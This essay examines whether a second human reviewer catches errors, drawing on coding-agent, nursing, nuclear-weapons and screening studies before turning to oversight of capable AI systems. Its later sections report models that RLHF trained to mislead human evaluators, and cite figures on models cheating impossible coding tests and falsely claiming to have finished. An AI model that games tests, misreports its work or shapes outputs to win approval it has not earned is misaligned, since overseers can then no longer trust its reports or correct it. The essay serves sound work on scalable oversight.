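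AI systems have made the experiment easier to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little human help. They used 69 combinations of agent, underlying model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed all 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of them failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the failing programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes a different circle. This mistake appeared in programs from different companies' agents and in all three programming languages.

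Voting again helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful. But one program had 10,469 failures, more than half the total for all 48, while the other 47 averaged about 173. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting that one program. The worst groups of three still had 419 failures after voting.

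These experiments show that separate work, different training and even different AI systems are not enough to make mistakes independent. They don't measure how often two human reviewers miss the same defect, because reviewing a program is a different task from writing one, and a reviewer may spot a mistake that he would have made himself.

### Approval by people who cannot tell

Independence alone is not enough either. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are bad. Two reviewers who know nothing about the subject each approve 90% of the outputs, good or bad, and their decisions are independent.

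The first reviewer approves 810 of 900 good outputs and 90 of 100 bad ones. The second approves 729 of those good outputs and 81 of those bad ones. Together they pass 81% of the good outputs and 81% of the bad ones, so 10% of the outputs with two approvals are bad, the same share as before any review.

The organization might not notice, because rejecting 190 outputs looks like diligence. If it measures only the catch rate, it will see that adding the second reviewer nearly doubled it, from 10 of the 100 bad outputs to 19. But the pair also rejected 171 good outputs, and rejecting 190 outputs at random would have worked as well on average.

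Suppose instead that each reviewer is competent, approving 95% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If they start with 900 good outputs and 100 bad ones, 855 good and 20 bad remain after one review, so 2.3% of the approved outputs are bad. After two reviews, about 812 good and four bad remain, so 0.5% are bad.

This is because each independent approval multiplies the odds that an output is bad by the ratio of the reviewer's approval rate for bad outputs to their approval rate for good ones. For the competent reviewers this ratio is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, so each approval cuts the odds to about a fifth. For the ignorant ones it is 0.90/0.90, or 1, so no number of approvals changes the odds.

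The second review can make things slightly worse. Suppose the two competent reviewers pass the same 20 bad outputs because both lack the knowledge to see what is wrong with them, but still reject good outputs independently. The second reviewer then removes about 43 good outputs and no bad ones, so the bad share rises from 2.3% to 2.4%. The increase is tiny, but the organization has paid for a second review with no benefit.

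### A veto and a majority vote

All the pairs so far worked under a veto, so a single rejection blocked an output. A majority vote, which requires approval from more than half of the reviewers, gives the same result with two reviewers because both must approve. With three reviewers, an output can pass a majority vote despite one rejection. Another possible rule is that one approval is enough, which is what happens in practice if the author of a rejected output can take it to someone else.

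The table uses the same illustrative competent reviewers, with independent mistakes, and 1,000 outputs of which 100 are bad.

| Arrangement | Good outputs approved (of 900) | Bad outputs approved (of 100) | Bad share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Two, both must approve | 812 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Two, one approval is enough | 898 | 36 | 3.9% |
| Three, all must approve | 772 | About 1 | 0.1% |
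| Three, majority decides | 893 | 10 | 1.2% |

A majority of three reviewers approves more good outputs and fewer bad ones than a single reviewer. Giving each of the three a veto lets through far fewer bad outputs but also rejects 128 good ones. If one approval is enough, adding a second reviewer does harm, because a bad output then has two chances to be approved.

Majority voting works poorly when most reviewers would miss the same defect. For the obscure defects that each reviewer catches only 5% of the time, three reviewers stop the output about 14% of the time if any one of them can block it. If two of the three must object, they stop it only 0.7% of the time. This is worse than a single reviewer because the one person who understands the problem is usually outvoted. Eckhardt and Lee proved a general result for programs. On any input where more than half of the population of programs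 fails, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Whether to compare two programs or take a majority of three depends on whether the system can safely stop. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed, since a train can wait at a red light. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed beyond a set limit, because the crew had backup procedures for landing safely. But some aircraft systems have to keep working, and for those a third program allows a majority to give an answer when two disagree.

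Mark Joseph, a critic of the 1986 experiment, argued that the whole system should not count as failing when a majority of its programs fail in different ways, since it would then produce no output rather than a wrong one. Knight and Leveson replied that, by this standard, a program that stopped every time it ran would be perfectly reliable. Similarly, a reviewer with a veto can block all bad outputs by rejecting everything.

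## How well second checks work in hospitals, weapons handling, medicine and peer review

In many hospitals, a nurse must ask a colleague to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. Researchers have studied these checks for decades, sometimes by planting errors and counting how many the nurses catch. They have measured figures of the kind that the worked examples above had to assume. Part of the check is matching, such as comparing the name on a vial with the name on the order. Other parts need arithmetic, and a few need medical judgement.

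### Wrong vials and wrong doses

Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses care for a simulated adult patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They randomly assigned 21 pairs to give insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, and 22 pairs to give midazolam, a sedative that one nurse could check alone. The researchers planted a vial of the wrong drug and a wrong dose in both scenarios and observed whether the nurses noticed.

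A single check caught the wrong vial 54% of the time, and a double check caught it every time. Nurses could see this error by comparing the label with the order, so the task is close to the missile officers' comparison of codes. The wrong dose was harder to catch because the right dose depended on the patient's weight, and nurses had to calculate it before they could see the error. A single check caught the wrong dose only 9% of the time, and a double check 33%.

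The second nurse stopped more additional errors with the vial than with the dose. Out of 100 wrong vials, the double check would stop 46 more than a single check and miss none. Out of 100 wrong doses, it would stop 24 more and miss 67. The relative improvement was larger for the dose, where detection rose almost fourfold compared with less than twofold for the vial, because a single check caught so few wrong doses.

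*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, reports that double checking multiplied the odds of catching the wrong dose by five. This estimate is rough because it rests on seven pairs in one group and two in the other, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.90 (slightly worse than a single check) to almost 28.

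Koyama and colleagues also point out that the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may take more care with insulin whatever the policy. The results give some support to this. If two nurses each caught 9% of wrong doses and their misses were independent, together they would catch about 17%, and for the vial they would catch 79%. The pairs did better than that on both errors, which is hard to explain by the second nurse alone. But four of the 22 single-check pairs chose to double-check anyway, which probably made the single check look better than it was. In some double-check pairs, the second nurse did harm by rushing the first nurse or reassuring one who had rightly begun to worry.

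*Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit, lists other results that vary just as widely. Second checks caught 95% of the errors researchers planted in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders, however busy the checkers were. In a simulation, second nurses caught only 15% of the cases in which a medicine was about to go to the wrong patient. Their checklist did not tell them to verify the patient's identity. With a checklist that did, they caught 80%. The improvement came from a written instruction to compare two particular things, with the same number of people checking.

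### Two nurses who check separately

ISMP attributes much of the value of a second check to its independence. In an *independent check*, the second nurse does not know what the first one found or expects. In a *primed check*, the first nurse has shared information that may steer the second, as in ISMP's example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?"

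The advice is sensible, but for a long time it had little direct evidence behind it. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomized trial published in March 2026, compared the two methods using 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses worked in pairs through 41 two-hour simulations, and each pair did some rounds with each method, in random order. The simulations included 1,160 doses and 640 chances to catch an error.

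Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors with a single check and 77.7% with an independent double check. The last column of the table shows what two checks would catch if each missed errors at the single-check rate and their misses were independent. It comes from squaring the miss rate, not from the trial.

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
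| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Overall, the second check removed about a third of the misses, whereas an independent check would have removed two-thirds. Experienced nurses came fairly close to the result expected from independent checks. Less experienced nurses seem to have done worse with two checks than with one, but the difference is well within the margin of error, so it's safer to conclude that they gained nothing measurable.

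Shared difficulty probably accounts for some of the shortfall, as the formula for shared misses would suggest. The trial also found evidence of *social loafing*, the tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The formula treats each reviewer's miss rate as fixed, but here the first nurse's miss rate seems to have gone up because somebody else was going to look.

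The independent check also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. That extra time would be well worth spending for a 19-point gain among experienced nurses, but wasted if the other nurses gain nothing.

### What happens on the wards

A simulation can show what nurses do when researchers ask them to check separately. Seven trained observers instead watched nurses on ordinary working days at a children's hospital in Sydney between April and September 2016. They followed 298 nurses on nine wards and recorded 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses two nurses had checked then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts.

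The hospital's policy was unusually clear. It required an independent check by a second nurse for most medicines, told nurses not to give each other details beforehand, and included a flow chart. It applied to 3,563 of the observed doses:

- 36 doses (1.0%) received an independent check.
- 3,296 doses (92.5%) received a primed check.
- 231 doses (6.5%) received an incomplete check or none.

The nurses almost never did the kind of check that the policy described. They still complied very well by the usual measure, because two of them took part more than nine times out of ten.

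The mandatory checks made no detectable difference. The observers found 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the others. These rates are high because they include any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except mistimed doses. After adjusting for 13 characteristics of the nurses, patients and circumstances, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.89, where 1 means no difference and a lower number means fewer errors among the checked doses. The confidence interval was wide (0.65 to 1.21), partly because so few doses went unchecked. A moderate benefit or a small harm is therefore still possible.

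The result was different for the 1,577 doses that didn't need a second check, such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics. Nurses asked for one anyway for 416 of them, and those had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for the rest. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.71, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.95. Most of the difference was in wrong-dose errors.

Independence can't explain this, because only seven of the 416 voluntary checks were independent. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, and the colleague then checks that point. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which fits that explanation. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking, and they may have been more careful then. The researchers adjusted for multitasking, but no adjustment can fully separate the effect of a check from the effects of which nurses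 ask for one and whether they have time to ask.

Each of the hospital's mandatory checks took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for a second nurse. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day, at a cost of about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

### Why nurses check together

The Sydney nurses may not have read the policy closely, but nurses also have other reasons to share information. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners thought a double check had to be independent, while three-quarters preferred to check together. A colleague who silently repeats every step can seem slow or distrustful, especially to someone in a hurry.

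*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies, ten on what affects whether nurses carry out these checks and four on ways to get them to do so more often. Nurses face interruptions, crowded medication rooms and heavy workloads, and sometimes there is no second nurse to ask. Some deliberately skip the check when the risk seems low or when they trust themselves and their colleague. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be a rational adaptation to competing demands. They also warn that a documented check does not prove that two people thought about the medicine, because checks in practice range from truly separate to primed.

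Even a properly independent check has limits that more staff would not remove. ISMP distinguishes errors that come from one person, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. A second person will rarely make the same slip, but a bad label can mislead both people. Separating the checkers does not prevent these shared errors, just as working separately did not prevent programmers from making geometry mistakes in common in the experiments on independent programs.

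### What the reviews conclude

Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies of double checking published by October 2018. They rated only three as good, and only two of those compared errors with and without a second check. They counted one of these, the trial by Douglass and colleagues, as showing no significant association. The other followed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital and found much lower odds of an error when two nurses checked (an odds ratio of 0.44). But the Finnish researchers did not define a double check, so it's unclear what the nurses did that worked.

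Two larger trials had weaker methods. In a 1992 trial on three wards for elderly patients, which covered 129,234 doses, the error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 with double checks and 2.98 with single checks, or about one error avoided for every 1,160 doses. The researchers relied on charts and voluntary incident reports, and probably missed most of the errors. In a later trial of insulin injections, one group reported its own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records of the other group. This biased the comparison in favor of double checks, but their apparent benefit was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the same nurse giving many injections.

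Koyama and colleagues also cite an observational study of 2,000 doses at a British children's hospital. Nurses there double-checked 11 of the 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. They did the matching together and mostly left the calculation to one person, although the nurses studied by Douglass and colleagues missed errors most often in the calculation.

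They concluded that there is not enough evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors or less harm than single checks. No study had measured harm. They estimated that about 1% to 4% of medication errors hurt the patient, so even a check that removed many errors might prevent few injuries, though it could still be worth having if it stopped a rare catastrophe. Seven years later, Zhao and colleagues also wrote that good evidence of benefit was lacking.

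Koyama and colleagues showed that nobody had demonstrated that double checking works, so it may still work. People sometimes overstate this finding. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a later review, cites Koyama and colleagues as having shown that double checking is not effective as nurses carry it out. The 2026 trial suggests that it does work for some nurses when they check separately, but the Sydney figures suggest that nurses rarely check separately unless a researcher asks them to.

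### Nuclear warheads flown by mistake

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under one wing. Nobody had authorized transporting the warheads, and nobody involved in the flight knew they were on board. The Air Force was moving old cruise missiles with their warheads removed, and planned to send two pylons of six missiles each.

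The *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, explains what went wrong. Staff at Minot changed the movement plan to replace one of the pylons with another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They did not update the documents that crews used for their daily work. Those still listed the original pylon, and nobody had removed its warheads.

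From the outside, a cruise missile with a nuclear warhead looks the same as one without, so the procedure required four separate groups to verify the payload:

1. The crew that opened the storage facility had to verify every weapon inside before anyone did anything else, which should take about 45 minutes. They did not do it properly, and another crew was already attaching the trailer to its tow vehicle while they worked.
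2. The convoy crew had to verify the payload before towing the missiles away.
3. The crew chief had to verify it before accepting the missiles at the aircraft.
4. The aircrew had to check each missile before accepting the load.

None of the last three groups followed the procedure. If each check had independently missed a warhead one time in 100, the chance of all four missing it would have been one in 100 million. But every group believed the missiles were inert, and each had reason to suppose the group before it had looked. Some of the other crews the board interviewed did not think the instruction to "verify" the payload required a physical inspection.

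The safeguards had weakened gradually. Crews had once marked the inert missiles with orange cones and placards on several sides of the pylon, but by 2007 Minot was using a single sheet of paper. Each handover had also once required a signed document listing the weapons by serial number. The Air Force still required this for the warheads of its land-based missiles but no longer did for bomber weapons. Inspectors did not detect these changes, perhaps because an inspection sometimes required a unit to prepare only one aircraft.

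The convoy crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found the warheads, so the check worked once someone did it. It required no expert judgement about nuclear weapons. Minot therefore differs from cases in which reviewers look carefully and still can't see the defect. Even when a task has a clear reference standard, checkers who don't consult that standard provide no protection.

The board recommended bringing back the signed handover with serial numbers and storing nuclear weapons apart from everything else, rather than adding a fifth check. Somebody has to read the serial number off the missile, which makes it harder to sign the form without looking. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that when the board's task force reviewed the Air Force's progress three and a half years after the incident, it recommended fewer inspections of nuclear bomber and missile units.

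### When more guards may mean less security

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made a general argument against adding people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan argued that this could make them less secure, for three reasons.

The first is *common-mode error*, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Ten guards who all trust the same false message are hardly better than one. The second is *social shirking*, in which each guard does a little less because others are there, much like the loafing in the nursing trial. The third is *overcompensation*, in which people take more risks because the extra protection makes them feel safer.

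All three could also affect reviewers. Two people who read the same misleading summary could make the same mistake, which is a common-mode failure. A reviewer who knows that a colleague will read the same pages tomorrow may skim them today. A manager may release a system sooner, or give it more important work, because two people signed the form. Counting the defects reviewers catch would not reveal this last effect, since they might be doing as well as before.

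Leaving the work to the other person is much less of a danger in a launch control center, where nothing happens unless both officers act, than in a review, where a lazy reviewer can approve without checking.

The evidence for Sagan's argument is mixed. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of the three effects. A simulation can show that an effect follows from certain assumptions about how guards behave, but not how often real guards behave that way. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn suggested other ways extra guards could do harm, such as by weakening guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. He also cited interviews with guards as some evidence that the effects he described were occurring at US nuclear power plants.

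But Bunn thought these arguments showed only that people should think carefully about the number of guards. He thought adding more might still bring a substantial benefit, and said Sagan acknowledged this too. The nursing results seem to support this more cautious view. Loafing occurred, but experienced nurses still caught many more errors with two independent checks than with one.

### Second opinions on matters of judgement

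Most of the checks described so far had a right answer that somebody could look up or calculate. Emergency physicians often have to diagnose patients with incomplete information and no such answer to check against. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* summarizes a randomized trial in which pairs of emergency physicians regularly cross-checked each other's cases. Adverse events were significantly less common than during periods of ordinary care.

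This is good evidence that a second person can help with judgement as well as matching. Both doctors had the training to judge the case, and explaining a patient to a colleague may expose a gap the first doctor had not noticed. Most of the reduction was in near misses, mistakes that could have hurt a patient but didn't, so the trial is weaker evidence that cross-checking prevents injuries.

Peer review at scientific journals is a weaker check. An editor usually sends a manuscript to two or more reviewers, who write their reports separately, so they are more independent than the Sydney nurses. But they have less to compare the work with. Reviewers often see neither the raw data nor the program that analyzed it, and a mistake in either may not show in the text. If both reviewers come from the paper's field, they may share its bad habits, and both may know too little statistics to question an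 unusual method.

Reviewers also judge both whether the work is sound and whether it deserves a place in the journal. Able reviewers can reasonably disagree about the second question, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that one of them missed a flaw. When both recommend publication, the editor doesn't know whether either of them checked the calculations. Ordinary reviews leave no record of what everyone overlooked, so an editor who wanted to know what share of errors reviewers catch would have to plant errors in a manuscript, much as Douglass and colleagues did with the vials and doses.

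Breast cancer screening is the best example of a second judgement being useful. In several European countries, two trained readers, usually radiologists, examine each woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). If they disagree about whether to call her back for more tests, they discuss the case or a third reader decides. Cancers can be small and faint, and a reader working through a long list of mostly normal images may miss one. These misses are partly lapses of attention, so the second reader often won't make the same ones.

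Settling disagreements this way also avoids the drawbacks of the simpler voting rules. The program can still catch many of the extra cancers that a second reader finds, without calling back every woman whom only one reader flagged.

Mammogram readers have the relevant skill and a narrow question to answer, which is whether something on the image needs another look. They may answer it for thousands of mammograms a year, while a reviewer of an AI system's research report might never see another report like it.

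The readers also find out, at least some of the time, whether they were right, because a woman who returns for more tests may have a biopsy. If the first reader passed her mammogram, the second reader questioned it, and the biopsy finds cancer, the program can count that case as one the second reader added. Over a year, it can compare the number of such cases with the cost of the extra reading and the number of healthy women called back. The program can therefore measure how much a second reading helps instead of assuming that it does, and it will eventually find out if a particular reader adds almost nothing.

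Some cancers look so much like normal tissue that both readers will miss them. Screening programs learn about many of these when a woman develops symptoms before her next appointment. The readers can then recheck the old images to see whether the cancer was visible.

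## When neither reviewer has the expertise

Both readers of a mammogram know what a tumor can look like, even if one of them misses it when tired, but two people reviewing an AI system's output may not know what its defects look like. The *expertise gap* is the difference between the knowledge needed to judge an output and the knowledge the reviewers have. If the gap is wide enough, the reviewers can't tell good outputs from bad ones, and extra approvals don't change the share of bad outputs, as with the two ignorant reviewers in the earlier calculation.

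### Who has the missing knowledge

Sometimes neither reviewer has the necessary knowledge, but other people do. Suppose two web developers have to approve encryption code that an AI system wrote. A cryptographer might see within minutes that the program reuses a number that must be used only once. The developers see tidy code that passes its tests, and a third developer would see the same. The company needs a cryptographer, but it may not know that because it hasn't asked one.

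Sometimes no one person has all the expertise needed to judge an output. A report on a drug trial, for example, may need a doctor, a statistician and a programmer. A second reviewer can help a great deal if she has expertise that the first lacks. In the earlier example, two reviewers with opposite strengths caught 90.5% of defects, compared with 54.4% for two with identical strengths. But some defects are in a part of the work that the specialist who would recognize them doesn't check. The program might count relapses in a way that any doctor would question, but the doctor never reads that line of code and the statistician has no reason to doubt it.

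Sometimes nobody has the necessary knowledge yet. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect that this may happen with research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Methods for controlling systems far more capable than humans may rest on concepts that humans don't have, or on patterns that an AI system has learned from more data than anyone could read. No choice of reviewers can supply this knowledge, though people might slowly gain it by studying the new ideas.

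### How a novice decides whom to believe

A patient whose two doctors disagree has to choose between them without being able to judge the medicine. She can still look for indirect evidence, such as their qualifications, how their earlier patients fared, what other doctors think, or whether one of them dodges her questions.

If she brings a friend who also knows no medicine, he adds almost nothing by looking at the same diplomas, because she has already considered them. He is more useful if he finds new evidence, for example by phoning a former patient or noticing that one doctor never answered the question about side effects. A second novice can therefore help only by contributing something the first didn't have.

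Novices depend heavily on experts who check each other. The researcher johnswentworth (2023) defended a similar view in the discussion of his post *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* He pointed out that placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have at least a vague idea of what should work. In his view, people who buy expert work they couldn't do themselves usually rely on a standardized product and on experts who notice each other's mistakes.

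johnswentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write a simple program for keeping track of customers, and it came out slow and buggy. Commenter Simon Fischer objected that nobody needs to code to notice that a program is slow. johnswentworth agreed that his uncle had noticed. But his uncle couldn't tell a competent developer from an incompetent one beforehand. Users will eventually notice a defect they run into every day, whatever the reviewers knew. The worry is defects that stay hidden until they do serious damage.

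The novice's usual clues are also weaker when the expert is an AI system. An excellent record on other tasks is little evidence that the system is right about this one. A second AI system may agree with it because both make the same mistake, as the coding agents from different companies did with the circle through three points. And the system can answer every question at length and without hesitation even when it is wrong.

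### People checking an AI system that knows more than they do

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) put people in roughly this position in *Confirmation bias*. The paper is about *scalable oversight*, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used questions with two possible answers, drawn from contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

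In their first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. In a test beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

Alone, the participants were right 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Talking with the model raised this to 71%, but copying its original answers would have scored 75%. On the 192 questions the model had originally got wrong, the participants ended up right only 72 times (37.5%), worse than guessing.

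In 20 of those 72 successes, the model gave the right answer during the conversation after all. In 40, the participant noticed contradictions in its answers, pieced the right answer together by asking in several ways, or both. A person without the expertise can do this, although it would fail against a system that was consistently wrong.

Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. This made no reliable difference to their overall score (73% against 69% for the others). They did better on the questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence.

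For the second study, the researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, a participant:

1. gave a probability for each answer;
2. read an answer with reasons from GPT-4, a stronger model, which was right on 36 of the 48;
3. revised the probability;
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI;
5. gave a final probability.

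About half of them also received six questions, written by the same GPT-4 model, to guide their research. Another ten people, outside the randomized comparison, answered the questions using only web searches.

| Group | Average score | Spread of scores (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own answers | 75% | None |
| People who saw GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| People who saw its answer and its research questions | 73% | 6 points |
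| Ten people with no AI | 73% | 12 points |

The research questions GPT-4 suggested did not help. Specialists who looked at the 12 problems it had answered wrongly thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

The online research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many looked for something that contradicted the answer, found nothing, and counted that in its favor. One participant wrote about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The researchers call this *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. It persisted in a later batch of participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

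The spread of scores fits the idea that reading the same AI answer first makes reviewers' judgments more alike, which would leave a second reviewer with less to add. Somebody who copied GPT-4 every time would score exactly 75%, and two such people would miss the same 12 questions. People who saw its answers scored close to 75% and close to each other. The ten who worked without it varied far more. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main study, and two did worse than nearly everyone. But ten people is a small group, and nobody measured how often two participants missed the same question.

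The participants were not specialists, and the questions had only two answers each. The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), warns that the effect may be weaker when the judges are experts.

### When the reviewer knows something the AI system does not

An earlier experiment was more hopeful. Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than either the model or people working alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model, and Bowman and colleagues thought such tactics had contributed to the improvement.

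Recchia and colleagues found in the transcripts that, on factual questions, participants whose final answers were right had taken an average of 4.5 turns in the conversation, compared with 5.6 for those whose answers were wrong. Participants did best when they didn't consult the model at all. Longer conversations were also associated with wrong answers in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

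Recchia and colleagues suggest that the participants may have followed a simple strategy of answering the question if they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This would do better than either the person or the model alone, without anyone judging the model's reasoning. The evidence isn't conclusive, since people may talk longer about harder questions. It also doesn't cover the other half of the experiment, in which people answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. The researchers found no relation there between the length of a conversation and its success.

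The strategy works less well with better models. Suppose a model can answer 70 out of 100 questions, and a reviewer can answer 30, including 10 that the model can't. Together they can answer 80. Once a newer model can also answer those 10, the reviewer adds nothing, although she knows as much as before and may feel just as useful. A second reviewer helps only if she can answer a question that neither the model nor the first reviewer can.

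This also means the expertise gap changes over time. A company that tested its two reviewers last year and found them helpful can't assume they still are, because the new model may no longer make the errors they were good at catching.

### Outputs shaped to win approval

The reviewers lack expertise, and the system's developers may also have trained it to please non-experts like them.

Developers train many AI systems with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a system's outputs and training adjusts the system to produce outputs that would earn higher ratings. Training pushes the system away from errors the raters notice, but an output with an error they miss scores as well as a sound one, and perhaps better if it is more confident or easier to read.

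*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on answering questions about a text and on programming, two tasks whose answers a computer could check. The experimenters trained a copy of a model with RLHF and hired people through a freelancing site and universities to evaluate outputs from the original and the copy. They measured how often each version was right, how often people thought it was right, and how often people accepted a wrong output. For the last measure, they used only cases in which both versions were wrong, to make the comparison fair.

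They report that on both tasks, the training raised people's approval out of proportion to the improvement in correctness and made their judgments of the outputs less accurate. This harm came from training the model on approval when approval and correctness differ, although nobody had asked it to deceive anyone.

The models in that experiment are now old, and evidence from newer ones is less direct. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from developers' own reports that show the incentive hasn't gone away. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These evaluations were designed to elicit this behavior, and the figures don't show how often a reviewer would have believed the models.

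The earlier example of plain and obscure defects shows how this kind of training could affect a pair of reviewers. Suppose a system's outputs contain 1,000 defects in the same mix, each rater and reviewer misses 10% of plain defects and 95% of obscure ones, as before, and training removes exactly the defects the raters notice.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain defects | 500 | 50 |
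| Obscure defects | 500 | 475 |
| Caught by one reviewer | 475 (47.5%) | 69 (13%) |
| Caught by two reviewers | 544 (54%) | 96 (18%) |
| Added by the second reviewer | 69 | 27 |

The training is worthwhile because it nearly halves the number of defects. But the raters have in effect already done the first review, so the two reviewers are the second and third people to look for the same things. Real training is messier than this, and it could also introduce new defects that people find convincing, which would make the figures worse.

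### Persuasion that works on both reviewers

An AI system's explanation of its output can itself be persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which either an AI system or a human tried to persuade them.

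Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters. Extra coaching, including practice against the AI system that had beaten them, narrowed the debaters' gap but didn't close it.

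The advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a system to the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who received a larger share of them were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

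This is a problem for a reviewer who reads a long, confident explanation of something she can't check. A second reviewer with a different background might not help much, because the systems' advantage over humans held on all ten policy issues and was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups of listeners. The advantage was a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

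The comparison with reviewing has limits. The listeners were giving opinions on policy, and nobody had asked them to find errors or would hold them responsible for missing any. The researchers had also told the AI systems to persuade, whereas a company would normally tell its system to do a task and explain the result. Among people the researchers contacted again, a median of ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that wouldn't help a reviewer who approves the work the same afternoon.

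### Why errors gather where reviewers miss them

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute worry about a plan in which AI systems do more and more of the research needed to decide whether the next system is safe. They argue that the plan could go badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it.

The researcher Jan Leike distinguishes between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Success at a *crisp* task, such as a mathematical proof, is easy to verify, and experts agree on the right answer. A *fuzzy* task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. Others are hard because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Deciding what an experiment on a small model shows about a much more capable one is probably hard in this way.

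On such tasks they expect the remaining errors to be the ones that people overlook, mainly because of training for human approval. They add several other reasons:

- AI systems may make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. A research agent might name a file in a way that reveals to the model under test that someone is testing it.
- AI systems can produce research faster than people can read it, so reviewers may have to hurry.
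- Many copies of the same system share training and data, so their results are likely to be wrong together.
- Some arguments may be beyond human understanding.

Human reviewers can also share biases, which is a problem even if each piece of research is otherwise sound. Suppose that each of ten papers, on its own, would halve the odds that a new system is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the papers were independent, together they would cut the odds about a thousandfold. But if all ten assume the same theory of how such systems behave, and the theory is wrong, they may not cut the odds at all. Two reviewers who both accept the theory would approve all ten papers, and their agreement would make the system look even safer.

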